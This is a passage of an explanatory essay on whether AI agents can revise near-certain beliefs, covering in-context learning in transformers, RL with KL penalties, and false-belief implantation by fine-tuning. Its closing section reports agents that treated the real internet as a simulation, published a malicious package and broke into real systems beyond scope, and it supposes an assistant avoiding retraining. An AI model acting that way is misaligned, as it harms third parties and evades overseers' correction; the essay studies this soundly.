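The correction may also be small. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms don't prove a sentence, the remaining doubt about it is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is the sentence's complexity in bits and C is a positive constant. This minimum shrinks quickly as complexity grows, as do the weights in AIXI's prior.

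### If Rob were a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues did not apply their theorem to objectives, but we can apply it to Rob, the assistant that was certain a hotel booking was worth 40 to Alice. Suppose Rob's designers write "the booking is worth 40 to Alice" as a sentence that Rob can price. If they also make it an axiom, logical induction would make Rob's mistake permanent, because a trader could exploit any lasting doubt and the price would therefore have to go to 1.

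If the sentence doesn't follow from Rob's axioms and observations, its limiting price is below 1, even if Rob was once certain of it. Alice's refusals could then count as evidence against it. But the theorem allows Rob's doubt to be very small, so he might still be too confident to ask her, like the nearly certain robot in the off-switch game.

All of this assumes that Rob's objective depends on a claim that can be true or false. A logical inductor only assigns probabilities to sentences and doesn't choose actions, so a robot that used one would still need a utility function. If that function were fixed, like the chess program's preference for winning, it would have no probability for the inductor to revise.

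## Transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks

Rob, AIXI and the logical inductor all have probabilities that someone could in principle look up. A neural network has only numerical weights, none labelled as a probability, but it can behave as if it had a prior and updated it on its input. Researchers study this in transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. They train small ones on problems whose exact Bayesian answer they can calculate.

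### A prior that comes from training

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict coin tosses. Half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. The sequences don't include a label for the coin. Training adjusts the network's weights so that, on average, it gives the actual next toss as high a probability as possible.

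If the first toss is heads, the best prediction for the probability of heads on the second is the share of training sequences starting with heads that also have heads second. Of the sequences starting with heads, 80% come from the first coin, so the share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A Bayesian who began with a credence of 0.5 in each coin would also say 0.68. The network can learn to give this answer without anyone programming Bayes' theorem into it.

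The developer then freezes the weights. The network's predictions still improve as it reads more tosses from a coin. This is an example of in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference because the network does the heavy computation once, in training, and reuses the result.

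Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, credit the idea to work on meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks) by Ortega and colleagues, who showed that the Bayesian predictor is the best one for data generated by picking a task and then generating examples from it. Mikulik, Genewein and others found that trained networks come close to this predictor. The match is exact only with unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training.

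*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) turned the idea into a practical method, the prior-data fitted network. The designer writes a program that generates artificial datasets, then trains a transformer on them, so the program serves as the prior. TabPFN, a widely used model for predicting missing entries in tables, is one such network.

### Slopes of 1 and −1

Suppose every training task is a line through the origin with a slope of 1 or −1, equally often, plus noise with a variance of 1. After training, a user supplies points from a line with a slope of 3.

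The first point is x = 1, y = 3. It lies 2 above the value that a slope of 1 predicts and 4 above the value that a slope of −1 predicts. If the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is e^(−2²/2) to e^(−4²/2), or about 403 to 1 in favor of slope 1. An exact Bayesian with the training tasks as its prior therefore gives slope 1 a probability of about 99.8%. Its estimate of the slope is the average of 1 and −1 weighted by their probabilities, or 0.995.

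More data can't raise this estimate above 1, because no average of 1 and −1 is greater than 1. Both slopes give every range of y values a positive probability, so ordinary conditionalisation applies and a slope of 3 still has probability zero. As in Berk's result, credence concentrates on whichever of the two slopes fits the data better.

The table compares this with a normal prior over all slopes, with mean 0 and variance 1. After n points at x = 1, y = 3, the estimated slope under that prior is 3n/(n + 1).

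| Points seen | Estimate if only 1 and −1 are possible | Estimate if every slope is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 2 |
| 9 | Just under 1 | 2.7 |
| 99 | Just under 1 | 2.97 |

A real network could match either column. Long runs of points like these almost never occur in training, so training does little to determine how the network responds to them.

### The number of tasks that changes the prior

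In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which column transformers' predictions match. Each task had eight slopes, one per input number. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve and trained a transformer on sequences of up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25. They then tested it on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same bell curve. The training tasks stand in for the limited set of instructions developers can collect, and the bell curve stands in for everything they want an assistant to be able to do.

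They compared the transformer with two ideal Bayesian predictors, which later work called memorising and generalising. The memorising predictor assigns equal probability to each training task and zero to anything else. The generalising predictor uses the whole bell curve as its prior, which amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that fits slopes while pulling them towards zero. The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training tasks, so one would expect longer training to bring the transformer closer to it.

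With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor. Raventós and colleagues then gave it two and four times as much data from the same tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made it more like the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, the extra data made it more like the generalising predictor, even though memorising would have given it a lower training error.

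When trained on 2^15 tasks, the transformer did as well as the generalising predictor, even on tasks halfway between two training tasks. It could learn tasks that had zero probability in training, which a Bayesian whose prior includes only the training tasks could never do.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer did well on new tasks because it couldn't store thousands of tasks precisely and blurred them together. They blurred the memorising predictor's tasks by whatever amount helped it most on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. In a smaller network the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't move it. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

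These results are encouraging for anyone worried about a prior that leaves out the truth, but the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. If developers' examples all share the same mistake, the right objective may be much further from anything in training than the new tasks were.

### Simplicity against fit

Why would training favour a predictor with a higher training error? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but has to store every task. They write the log odds in its favour as

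γ × N^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (penalty for extra complexity),

where N is the number of training steps and γ and α are constants. Early in training the penalty matters most, so the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in fit can overtake the penalty, and a network that could learn new tasks loses the ability. With more training tasks the penalty is larger and this takes longer.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants, including one for the complexity penalty, and could then predict the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on regression problems. Larger networks had a smaller penalty and memorised more.

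Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on very many tasks eventually memorises them. Raventós and colleagues found that extra training only brought the network closer to the generalising predictor, while Wurgaft and colleagues see a slow drift towards memorising even with that many tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives that generalisation lasts longer with more tasks but eventually ends. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) conjectures that above some critical number of tasks the network never switches to memorising. If the drift is real, a developer could narrow what a network can learn later just by training it longer on the same tasks.

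Raventós and colleagues called the generalising behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it doesn't match the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian with a different prior, and that a preference for simple predictors can justify that prior. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't infer a network's prior from its training data.

Their formula also differs from full Bayesian updating in that it averages the two predictors' outputs with weights that depend on training and not on the prompt. Suppose a network trained on slopes of 1 and −1 puts 90% of the weight on memorising and 10% on generalising. Given endless data from a line with a slope of 3, its estimate would approach 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A Bayesian with a 10% credence in "every slope is possible" would raise that credence to about 98% after five points at x = 1, y = 3, and its estimate would continue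 towards 3. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on data from the training tasks, so 1.2 is an extrapolation. If the formula holds there, a small weight on generalising would help a network correct its estimate much less than a small credence helps a Bayesian.

### Where learning from the prompt stops

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, showed that the limit is exact for a single layer of "linear attention", a simplified part of a transformer. If some training tasks depend only on the first input and others only on the second, the network can also learn tasks that depend on both, although it saw none in training. Its error on these new tasks falls to the noise level as the prompt gets longer.

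If a task also depends on inputs that no training task used, the error never falls that far. Kwon and colleagues show that with unlimited examples it approaches

q × sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of independent directions in which the training tasks vary, θ is the angle between the new tasks and those directions, and σ² is the noise variance. With q = 2 and an angle of 30 degrees, the excess error is 0.5 however long the prompt. A small GPT-2-style transformer levelled off in the same way. The robots whose designers left out a feature had the same problem, because no correction could teach them to care about it.

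The mathematics of this simplified network also implies that, if it trained only on slopes of 1 and −1, it would estimate a slope of 3 correctly given long enough prompts. The network is too simple to represent the mistaken restriction to those two slopes. Its best weights depend only on the average squared slope, which is the same for "1 or −1" as for a bell curve with variance 1.

The wording of a prompt can have probability zero too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "revert" to mean "reply", when a model has mostly seen it mean "undo". If training never paired the word with replying, then by Bayes' theorem that task has probability zero once the word appears, and no number of example replies can raise it. If the examples also rule out every other task, the whole prompt had probability zero, and the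 training distribution doesn't determine an answer, just as John's credences didn't after he reread his test result.

A network still has to output something. Tong and colleagues prove that the examples can outweigh the strange word if the network in effect treats the word as a finite amount of evidence against the right task, because the word counts only once while the evidence from the examples keeps growing. But if every example has its own strange wording, the evidence against the right task can grow just as fast. They also point out that an agent can carry out a task that never appeared in training by breaking it into steps that did, though errors accumulate across the steps.

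### Testing language models

Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training data, so researchers test whether its predictions fit any prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. An analyst could ask a model to predict the result for one of the remaining patients, either immediately or after having it invent results for several others. Averaged over many sets of invented results, the second prediction should match the first, because invented results add no information. Any Bayesian who thinks the order of the patients doesn't matter will pass this test.

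If a model with this property gives an outcome a probability of 1, that probability will almost surely stay at 1, by the same averaging argument that showed certainties survive most exact measurements. Without the property, a model could become certain of an outcome, or stop being certain of it, just by reading its own output.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 simulated coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a medical example in words. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

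Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a less serious failure in ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. A Bayesian's average would be steady from the start, though a steady average doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 tosses of a biased coin. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to even odds and larger ones often became overconfident.

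Models update probabilities much more accurately when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior, the likelihoods and the experimental results. The models' probabilities were far from correct without reasoning, but recent open-weight models calculated them almost exactly when they could reason. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simulation and came close to the right answer.

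A model that works this way applies Bayes' theorem explicitly, so if the prompt gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, a correct calculation will leave it at zero. In a second test, a game of Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues avoided this by letting the model add new animals to its list each round, which they describe as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

They also found that a model may not have a single set of credences. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule they tested. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios. A model that seems certain of something in one conversation may therefore not be certain of it in another.

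### Tables unlike the training tables

Prior-data fitted networks are easier to study because their designers wrote the program that generated the training data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that the Bayesian guarantees of TabPFN, one of these networks, hold only for tasks whose structure its artificial training tables capture well enough, so its predictions can be less accurate and its probabilities less reliable on real lending data that differ from those tables.

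*Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) kept the network and training method the same and changed only the program that generated the artificial training tables. Different programs produced networks that did well on different real datasets. Statistical similarity between the artificial and real tables explained only part of this, so a designer can't rely on measuring that similarity to find out what a prior leaves out.

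Even when used as intended, these networks are only approximately Bayesian. *TabMGP* (2025) notes that TabPFN's predictions need not have the martingale property, and *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) finds that such models can give inconsistent predictions across a table's columns.

In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) train a transformer to infer its prior from its input. It first reads several datasets from related tasks and infers from them what kinds of task to expect. It matched exact Bayesian predictors even for some kinds of prior outside its training range. A user can therefore correct its prior by giving it different datasets, without retraining it.

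### Measuring a zero that nobody wrote down

Keeping a task out of training doesn't guarantee that the network gives it zero probability, because the network may still learn it from a prompt, as Raventós and colleagues found. The network's output probabilities don't show whether it rules out a task either. Language models give every possible next word a positive probability, apart from rounding, but the Bayesian who allowed only slopes of 1 and −1 also gave every range of y values a positive probability, while giving a slope of 3 zero probability.

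For a network, the most useful meaning of "probability zero" is that no number of examples in the prompt would make its predictions fit the task. Researchers can test this by adding examples and measuring the error. If the x values have a variance of 1 and the true slope is 3, the squared error of the two-slope Bayesian levels off at (3 − 1)² = 4 above the noise, while the error of the Bayesian who allows every slope falls to the noise level.

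A finite prompt can't show whether a network's starting credence in a hypothesis is zero or just very small. If a network updated exactly as a Bayesian would, 16 points at x = 1, y = 3 would raise its credence in "every slope is possible" from one in 500 billion to about even odds. If its error hadn't begun to fall by then, its starting credence could still be positive but smaller than that.

Aswadi and colleagues measure the prior more directly. They give the network an empty prompt, let it generate a long sequence of examples, and calculate which slopes fit that sequence best. Repeating this many times estimates the network's prior. Doing the same from a prompt with real examples estimates its updated beliefs. For a transformer trained on eight regression tasks, the recovered prior matched the training tasks, and the updated beliefs matched the memorising predictor's when the prompt came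 from one of those tasks.

When the prompt came from a new task, the recovered beliefs matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network differs from both or their method fails on such prompts, since the method relies on conditions they couldn't verify. They also don't know whether it works for large language models. Because the method relies on a limited number of samples, it can't rule out small probabilities. If none of 1,000 generated sequences has a slope near 3, the probability of such a slope could still be as high as about 0.3%.

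A network might never generate a slope of 3 without examples but still learn it when given ten. For an agent with a mistaken objective, the test that adds examples is more informative because it measures whether people could correct the agent by showing it what they want. Both tests keep the weights fixed, and further training could remove a zero probability or create a new one.

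## Language models tuned by reinforcement learning

Further training can change a large language model in ways a prompt can't, because it alters the network's weights. This training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In one common version, the best possible result has the form of a Bayesian update with the starting model as the prior.

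### The penalty and its optimum

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every sequence of tokens x a probability. Call this probability π₀(x) before the training and π(x) after it, and let r(x) be the reward for x. An algorithm that maximised only the average reward would end with a model that produces nothing but the highest-scoring sequence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and point out that it would be unwelcome even if the reward were perfect. Developers often prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

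J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's outputs. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given move away from π₀.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which π maximises J.

1. Since r(x) = β × log(exp(r(x)/β)), the reward and the penalty fit into one sum: J(π) = −β × Σ π(x) × log[π(x) / (π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β))].
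2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and define π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1.
3. Substituting π* into the sum gives J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The best new probability of an output is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

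Bayes' theorem has the same structure, with a prior, a likelihood and a constant that makes the results add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues make the match exact by treating exp(r(x)/β) as the probability that x is "optimal". This requires rewards of zero or less, which can be arranged by subtracting the same amount from every reward without changing π*. π* is then the starting model conditioned on its output being optimal.

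As in any Bayesian update, an output with probability zero keeps probability zero. Finite rewards also can't reduce a positive probability to zero, so this kind of update never makes a model certain to produce or avoid an output if it wasn't already.

### From one in a million to 2%

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns each token's score into a probability by raising e to the power of the score and dividing by the total for all tokens. Every token gets a positive probability because e to any finite power is positive. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that every finite sequence the generation rules permit then has a positive probability too. Exact zeros can still come from rounding, from a rule that blocks certain tokens, or from a sampling method that skips the least probable tokens at each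 step.

Suppose β is 0.1 and one output earns a reward 1 higher than all the others. The optimum multiplies that output's odds by exp(1/0.1) = exp(10), or about 22,000. If its probability started at one in a million, it ends at about 2%. Halving β would square the factor by which the odds are multiplied.

| Starting probability | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
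| One in 10^12 | One in 45 million | 0.05% |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 |

"Output" here can mean a class of outputs, such as all correct answers to a question. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable. If each of its 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.97, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in 10^13. The total probability of the answers that earn the reward is what matters for training.

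The formula assumes that the algorithm accounts for every possible output, but real training rewards only the outputs it samples. If correct answers have a total probability of one in 10^12, the chance that a million samples include a correct answer is about one in a million. Training will therefore almost certainly never reward a correct answer, however small the developer makes β. The assistant that never asked its user a question had a similar problem, but it was caused by a belief rather than by the rarity of the output.

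The same limit applies to anyone testing the model. Wu and colleagues calculate that a researcher who sees no success in 8,192 samples can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

### Does this training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

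Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting them try each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, in several families of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then solved more.

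In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 harder problems, another trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its starting model could solve. To check whether the starting models were guessing the final answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the 25 hardest school-level problems that one of those models had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They conclude that training makes the model sample good solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new ones. They attribute this to the number of possible outputs in language, which is so large that most departures from the starting model's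 usual outputs are nonsense and earn no reward.

The drop at 256 attempts doesn't always occur. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three kept the share of problems solved within 256 attempts at or slightly above the starting model's 69.1%.

ProRL's developers disagree, arguing that starting models keep up only in fields where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere. They used ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with tasks in mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. The method uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. By Korbak and colleagues' formula, each replacement turns the last posterior into a new prior. With β = 0.1, three full rounds would multiply the odds by exp(30), enough to raise an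 output's probability from one in 10^12 to about 91%, if the training ever sampled it.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, compared the ProRL models with the starting model, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a puzzle about colouring a network of 20 points, the trained model succeeded 88% of the time on one attempt, while the starting model almost never did. But the starting model solved 90% of these puzzles within 4,096 attempts, so the trained model's result is not clear evidence of a new ability. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but within 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

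Across all of Wu and colleagues' tests of the second ProRL model, the trained model and the starting model both solved 2,388 questions, only the trained model solved 48, and only the starting model solved 175. Some of the 48 may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning, since the starting model often wrote answers in a form the checking program wasn't designed to handle. Wu and colleagues corrected for this where they could.

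The 175 losses show that this training was not an exact Bayesian update. Wu and colleagues prove that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1. That update could therefore never make a model less likely to solve a question within k attempts. Real training changes weights that all outputs share, and it reinforces whichever correct answers it samples, so other correct answers can become rarer. Many of these experiments also leave out the penalty. Yue and colleagues dropped it from their comparison of algorithms, and when they tried a small one (β = 0.001), the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts than without one.

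### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine results on individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that training usually draws only eight or sixteen answers per problem. If one of eight is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't improve its result at 256 attempts, but it makes the model's answers less varied. An overall decline can therefore hide gains on individual problems. They found that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but no longer solved a larger number of others.

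They then trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong. On difficult tests, the trained model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did. With no correct answer to reinforce, training can only make the wrong answers less probable. This leaves more probability for all other answers, so a correct answer can become more probable even if it never appeared in training.

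A model can also gain from practice on easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of getting a solution right falls exponentially with its length. If the model gets each step right a quarter of the time, it gets a 20-step solution right about once in 10^12 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model gets the full solution right 12% of the time, even though training may never have sampled that solution.

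Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the role of sampling directly. Small models learned to do two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (dropping any carry). Qu then used reinforcement learning to train the models on sequences that mixed the two, rewarding them only when every step was right. Before that, some models had seen a few worked examples of mixed sequences.

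| Model | Worked examples of mixed sequences | Correct on one attempt, before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |

Gemma, an apparent exception, improved from zero without any worked examples, but its training still had rare successes to reward. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before the reinforcement learning began.

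Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model taught both methods reached at least 95% accuracy because it learned which method suits which puzzle. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50 to 60%. None developed a method it had not already learned.

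Qu concludes that the question has no general answer, because the result depends on what the starting model can already do. This fits the experiments better than either of the original positions. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Strictly speaking, an output isn't new if softmax gave it a positive probability before training. In practice, though, training can lead a model to a solution that never appeared in thousands of earlier samples, especially if the model can already do the parts. All of these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't set a limit on what larger training runs can add.

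A developer who wants to change how a model behaves faces the same obstacle as in mathematics. If a model almost never lets people interrupt it, it will rarely receive a reward for allowing interruptions, so the reward will do little to change its behavior.

### Training on supplied text

A developer can get around this obstacle by supplying the missing output through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make a given text more probable, even if the model would never have written it.

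A simplified model with one adjustable score per output makes the difference clear. If an output has probability p, a step of reinforcement learning changes its score on average in proportion to

p × (its reward − the average reward),

while a step of training on that output raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. For an output at one in 10^12, the first is about 10^−12 if the reward difference is 1, and the second is almost exactly 1. Supplied text has the strongest effect on the outputs that reinforcement learning can hardly reach.

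Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics problems. Within 256 attempts, the model solved at least as many problems as before on all six tests after supervised training, but fewer on four of them after reinforcement learning. On a set of university-level science problems, the model solved 41% on one attempt after reinforcement learning and 36% after supervised training, but within 256 attempts it solved 55% and 67% respectively. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on solutions from a stronger model outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists training on a stronger model's solutions, along with curricula, search and tool use, as ways to add solutions that the starting model lacks.

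Training on a text differs from conditionalising on its content. Suppose a Bayesian gives a claim a credence of 1% and reads it in a newspaper that prints true and false claims equally readily. The report is no evidence either way, so the credence stays at 1%. Training a language model on the same report makes the model more likely to output the claim, and the procedure does not take into account how reliable the model rates the newspaper. The size of the increase depends on the training settings and on how many copies of the report the developer includes.

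### Implanting a false belief

Researchers have used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what models appear to believe. They describe a world in which some false claim is true, have a language model generate many documents set in that world, and train a model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted this way.

To find out what makes the method work, the researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to revise the documents in different ways. Beliefs became substantially stronger when the documents matched the invented world more closely and when they stated the false claim more clearly and directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs on some tests.

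The models gave little weight to which people or institutions made a claim. A Bayesian would give this more weight, because a claim from a careful laboratory is better evidence than the same claim from a habitual liar. The result fits the view that fine-tuning bypasses the model's judgement of its evidence, but does not establish it. The result may hold only for this kind of experiment, and earlier work suggests that models can learn during training to give more weight to reliable-looking documents.

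Even so, the theorem about certainties doesn't limit fine-tuning, which doesn't multiply the old credence by a likelihood.

### Outputs, beliefs and objectives

The probability that a model writes a sentence is not its credence that the sentence is true. Suppose Rob, the assistant that was certain a hotel booking was worth 40 to Alice, were a language model. It might write "the booking is worth 40" with probability 0.99 because it believes this, because the prompt told it to, or because it is writing a story about a hotel. It might also give "the booking is worthless" a small probability, since softmax makes every probability positive, and still have no doubt that the booking is worth 40.

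Korbak and colleagues' formula describes a model's outputs, and tests that count solved problems measure how often those outputs are correct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved models' behaviour by changing the distribution of their final outputs, but did not reshape how they represented arithmetic errors internally. If Rob's developers rewarded it for writing "I may be wrong about what Alice wants", it could learn to write the sentence without becoming any less certain.

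The experiments with synthetic documents come closer to measuring beliefs, because they test whether an implanted claim holds up in different contexts. But the claims are about facts in the world, and whether changing a model's beliefs about such facts would change its aims depends on its design. Documents about Alice's hatred of expensive hotels could lead Rob to cancel the booking if its objective is whatever Alice wants. If Rob has a fixed preference for making bookings, it would learn from the same documents only that Alice will be annoyed.

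None of these experiments measured a model's objective. A model that learns to solve more mathematics problems may now aim at correct answers, at high scores or at nothing in particular, and its success rate could be the same in each case. The experiments therefore can't show whether a language model is certain of an objective, or whether training can correct a wrong one. They do show that training can change outputs and beliefs that the model would be unlikely to change without it.

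That change comes from outside the model: the developer chooses the reward and β, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. The optimum of the penalised objective looks like a posterior, but the model doesn't need to have a credence about which outputs are optimal, or to know that it is being trained. When a developer retrains Rob, Rob doesn't consider evidence and conclude that it was wrong. The developer is doing much the same as a programmer who overwrites the chess program's preference for winning.

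An outside trainer can therefore correct an agent that would stay certain forever through its own updating. But the trainer must notice the mistake, write a reward or a set of documents that doesn't repeat it, and still control the weights. If Rob understands that retraining would stop it from booking, it has the same reason to avoid the trainer as it had to keep Alice away from the switch.

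## AI agents that took real systems for a simulation

A language model working on a long task receives new evidence at every step while its weights stay the same. In 2026, two of Anthropic's Claude models kept concluding that they were in a simulation while they attacked real systems on the internet. An agent can keep a belief like this even at a probability below one if it thinks a good simulation would contain all the same evidence that the systems are real.

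Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a model had to find a secret piece of text, the "flag", on the computers of an invented company. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

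Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, took the internet for a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside machines as part of the exercise, but never called them simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs.

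### Signs of a real internet

Mythos 5 correctly believed that the exercise itself was simulated, and kept this belief when it reached the internet. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. When it found bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

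The agent also interpreted later signs that the systems were real as part of the simulation. It wrote that a collection of real web domains was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as scripted actors. It then accessed one company's live database.

The research model investigated more carefully, spending about 50,000 tokens on whether its surroundings were real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

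### How 99% can behave like certainty

Suppose an agent starts out 99% confident that it is in a simulation. It then sees three independent signs, each ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The odds that the setting is real rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and the agent's confidence that it is in a simulation falls to about 9%.

If the agent instead believes that a good simulation would show the same signs as a real system, each likelihood ratio is one, and its credence that it is in a simulation stays at 99% however many of these signs it sees. It doesn't need a credence of exactly 1 to stay equally sure after each sign, as Rob did to stay equally sure after each of Alice's refusals.

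Whether the reasoning is sound depends on how many simulations are that good. Suppose a real setting always shows the signs, some simulations also show all of them, and the rest show none.

| Share of simulations that would show all the signs | Credence in "simulation" after seeing them |
|---|---|
| All | 99% |
| One in 10 | 91% |
| One in 100 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 9% |

An agent that sets every ratio to one is assuming the first row. It had good reason to expect some kind of simulation, but much less reason to expect a working copy of the internet, including security companies that install new packages. The agent makes its excuse by starting with a high credence in simulations of every kind and then, once the signs appear, giving all of that credence to the rare kind that fits them. It can guard against this by estimating how good a simulation is likely to be before it looks at the signs.

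The table also shows why collecting more signs may not help. An agent in the second row drops to 91% and stays there, because the only simulations it hasn't ruled out are those that show every sign. It needs a test that even a very good simulation would probably fail.

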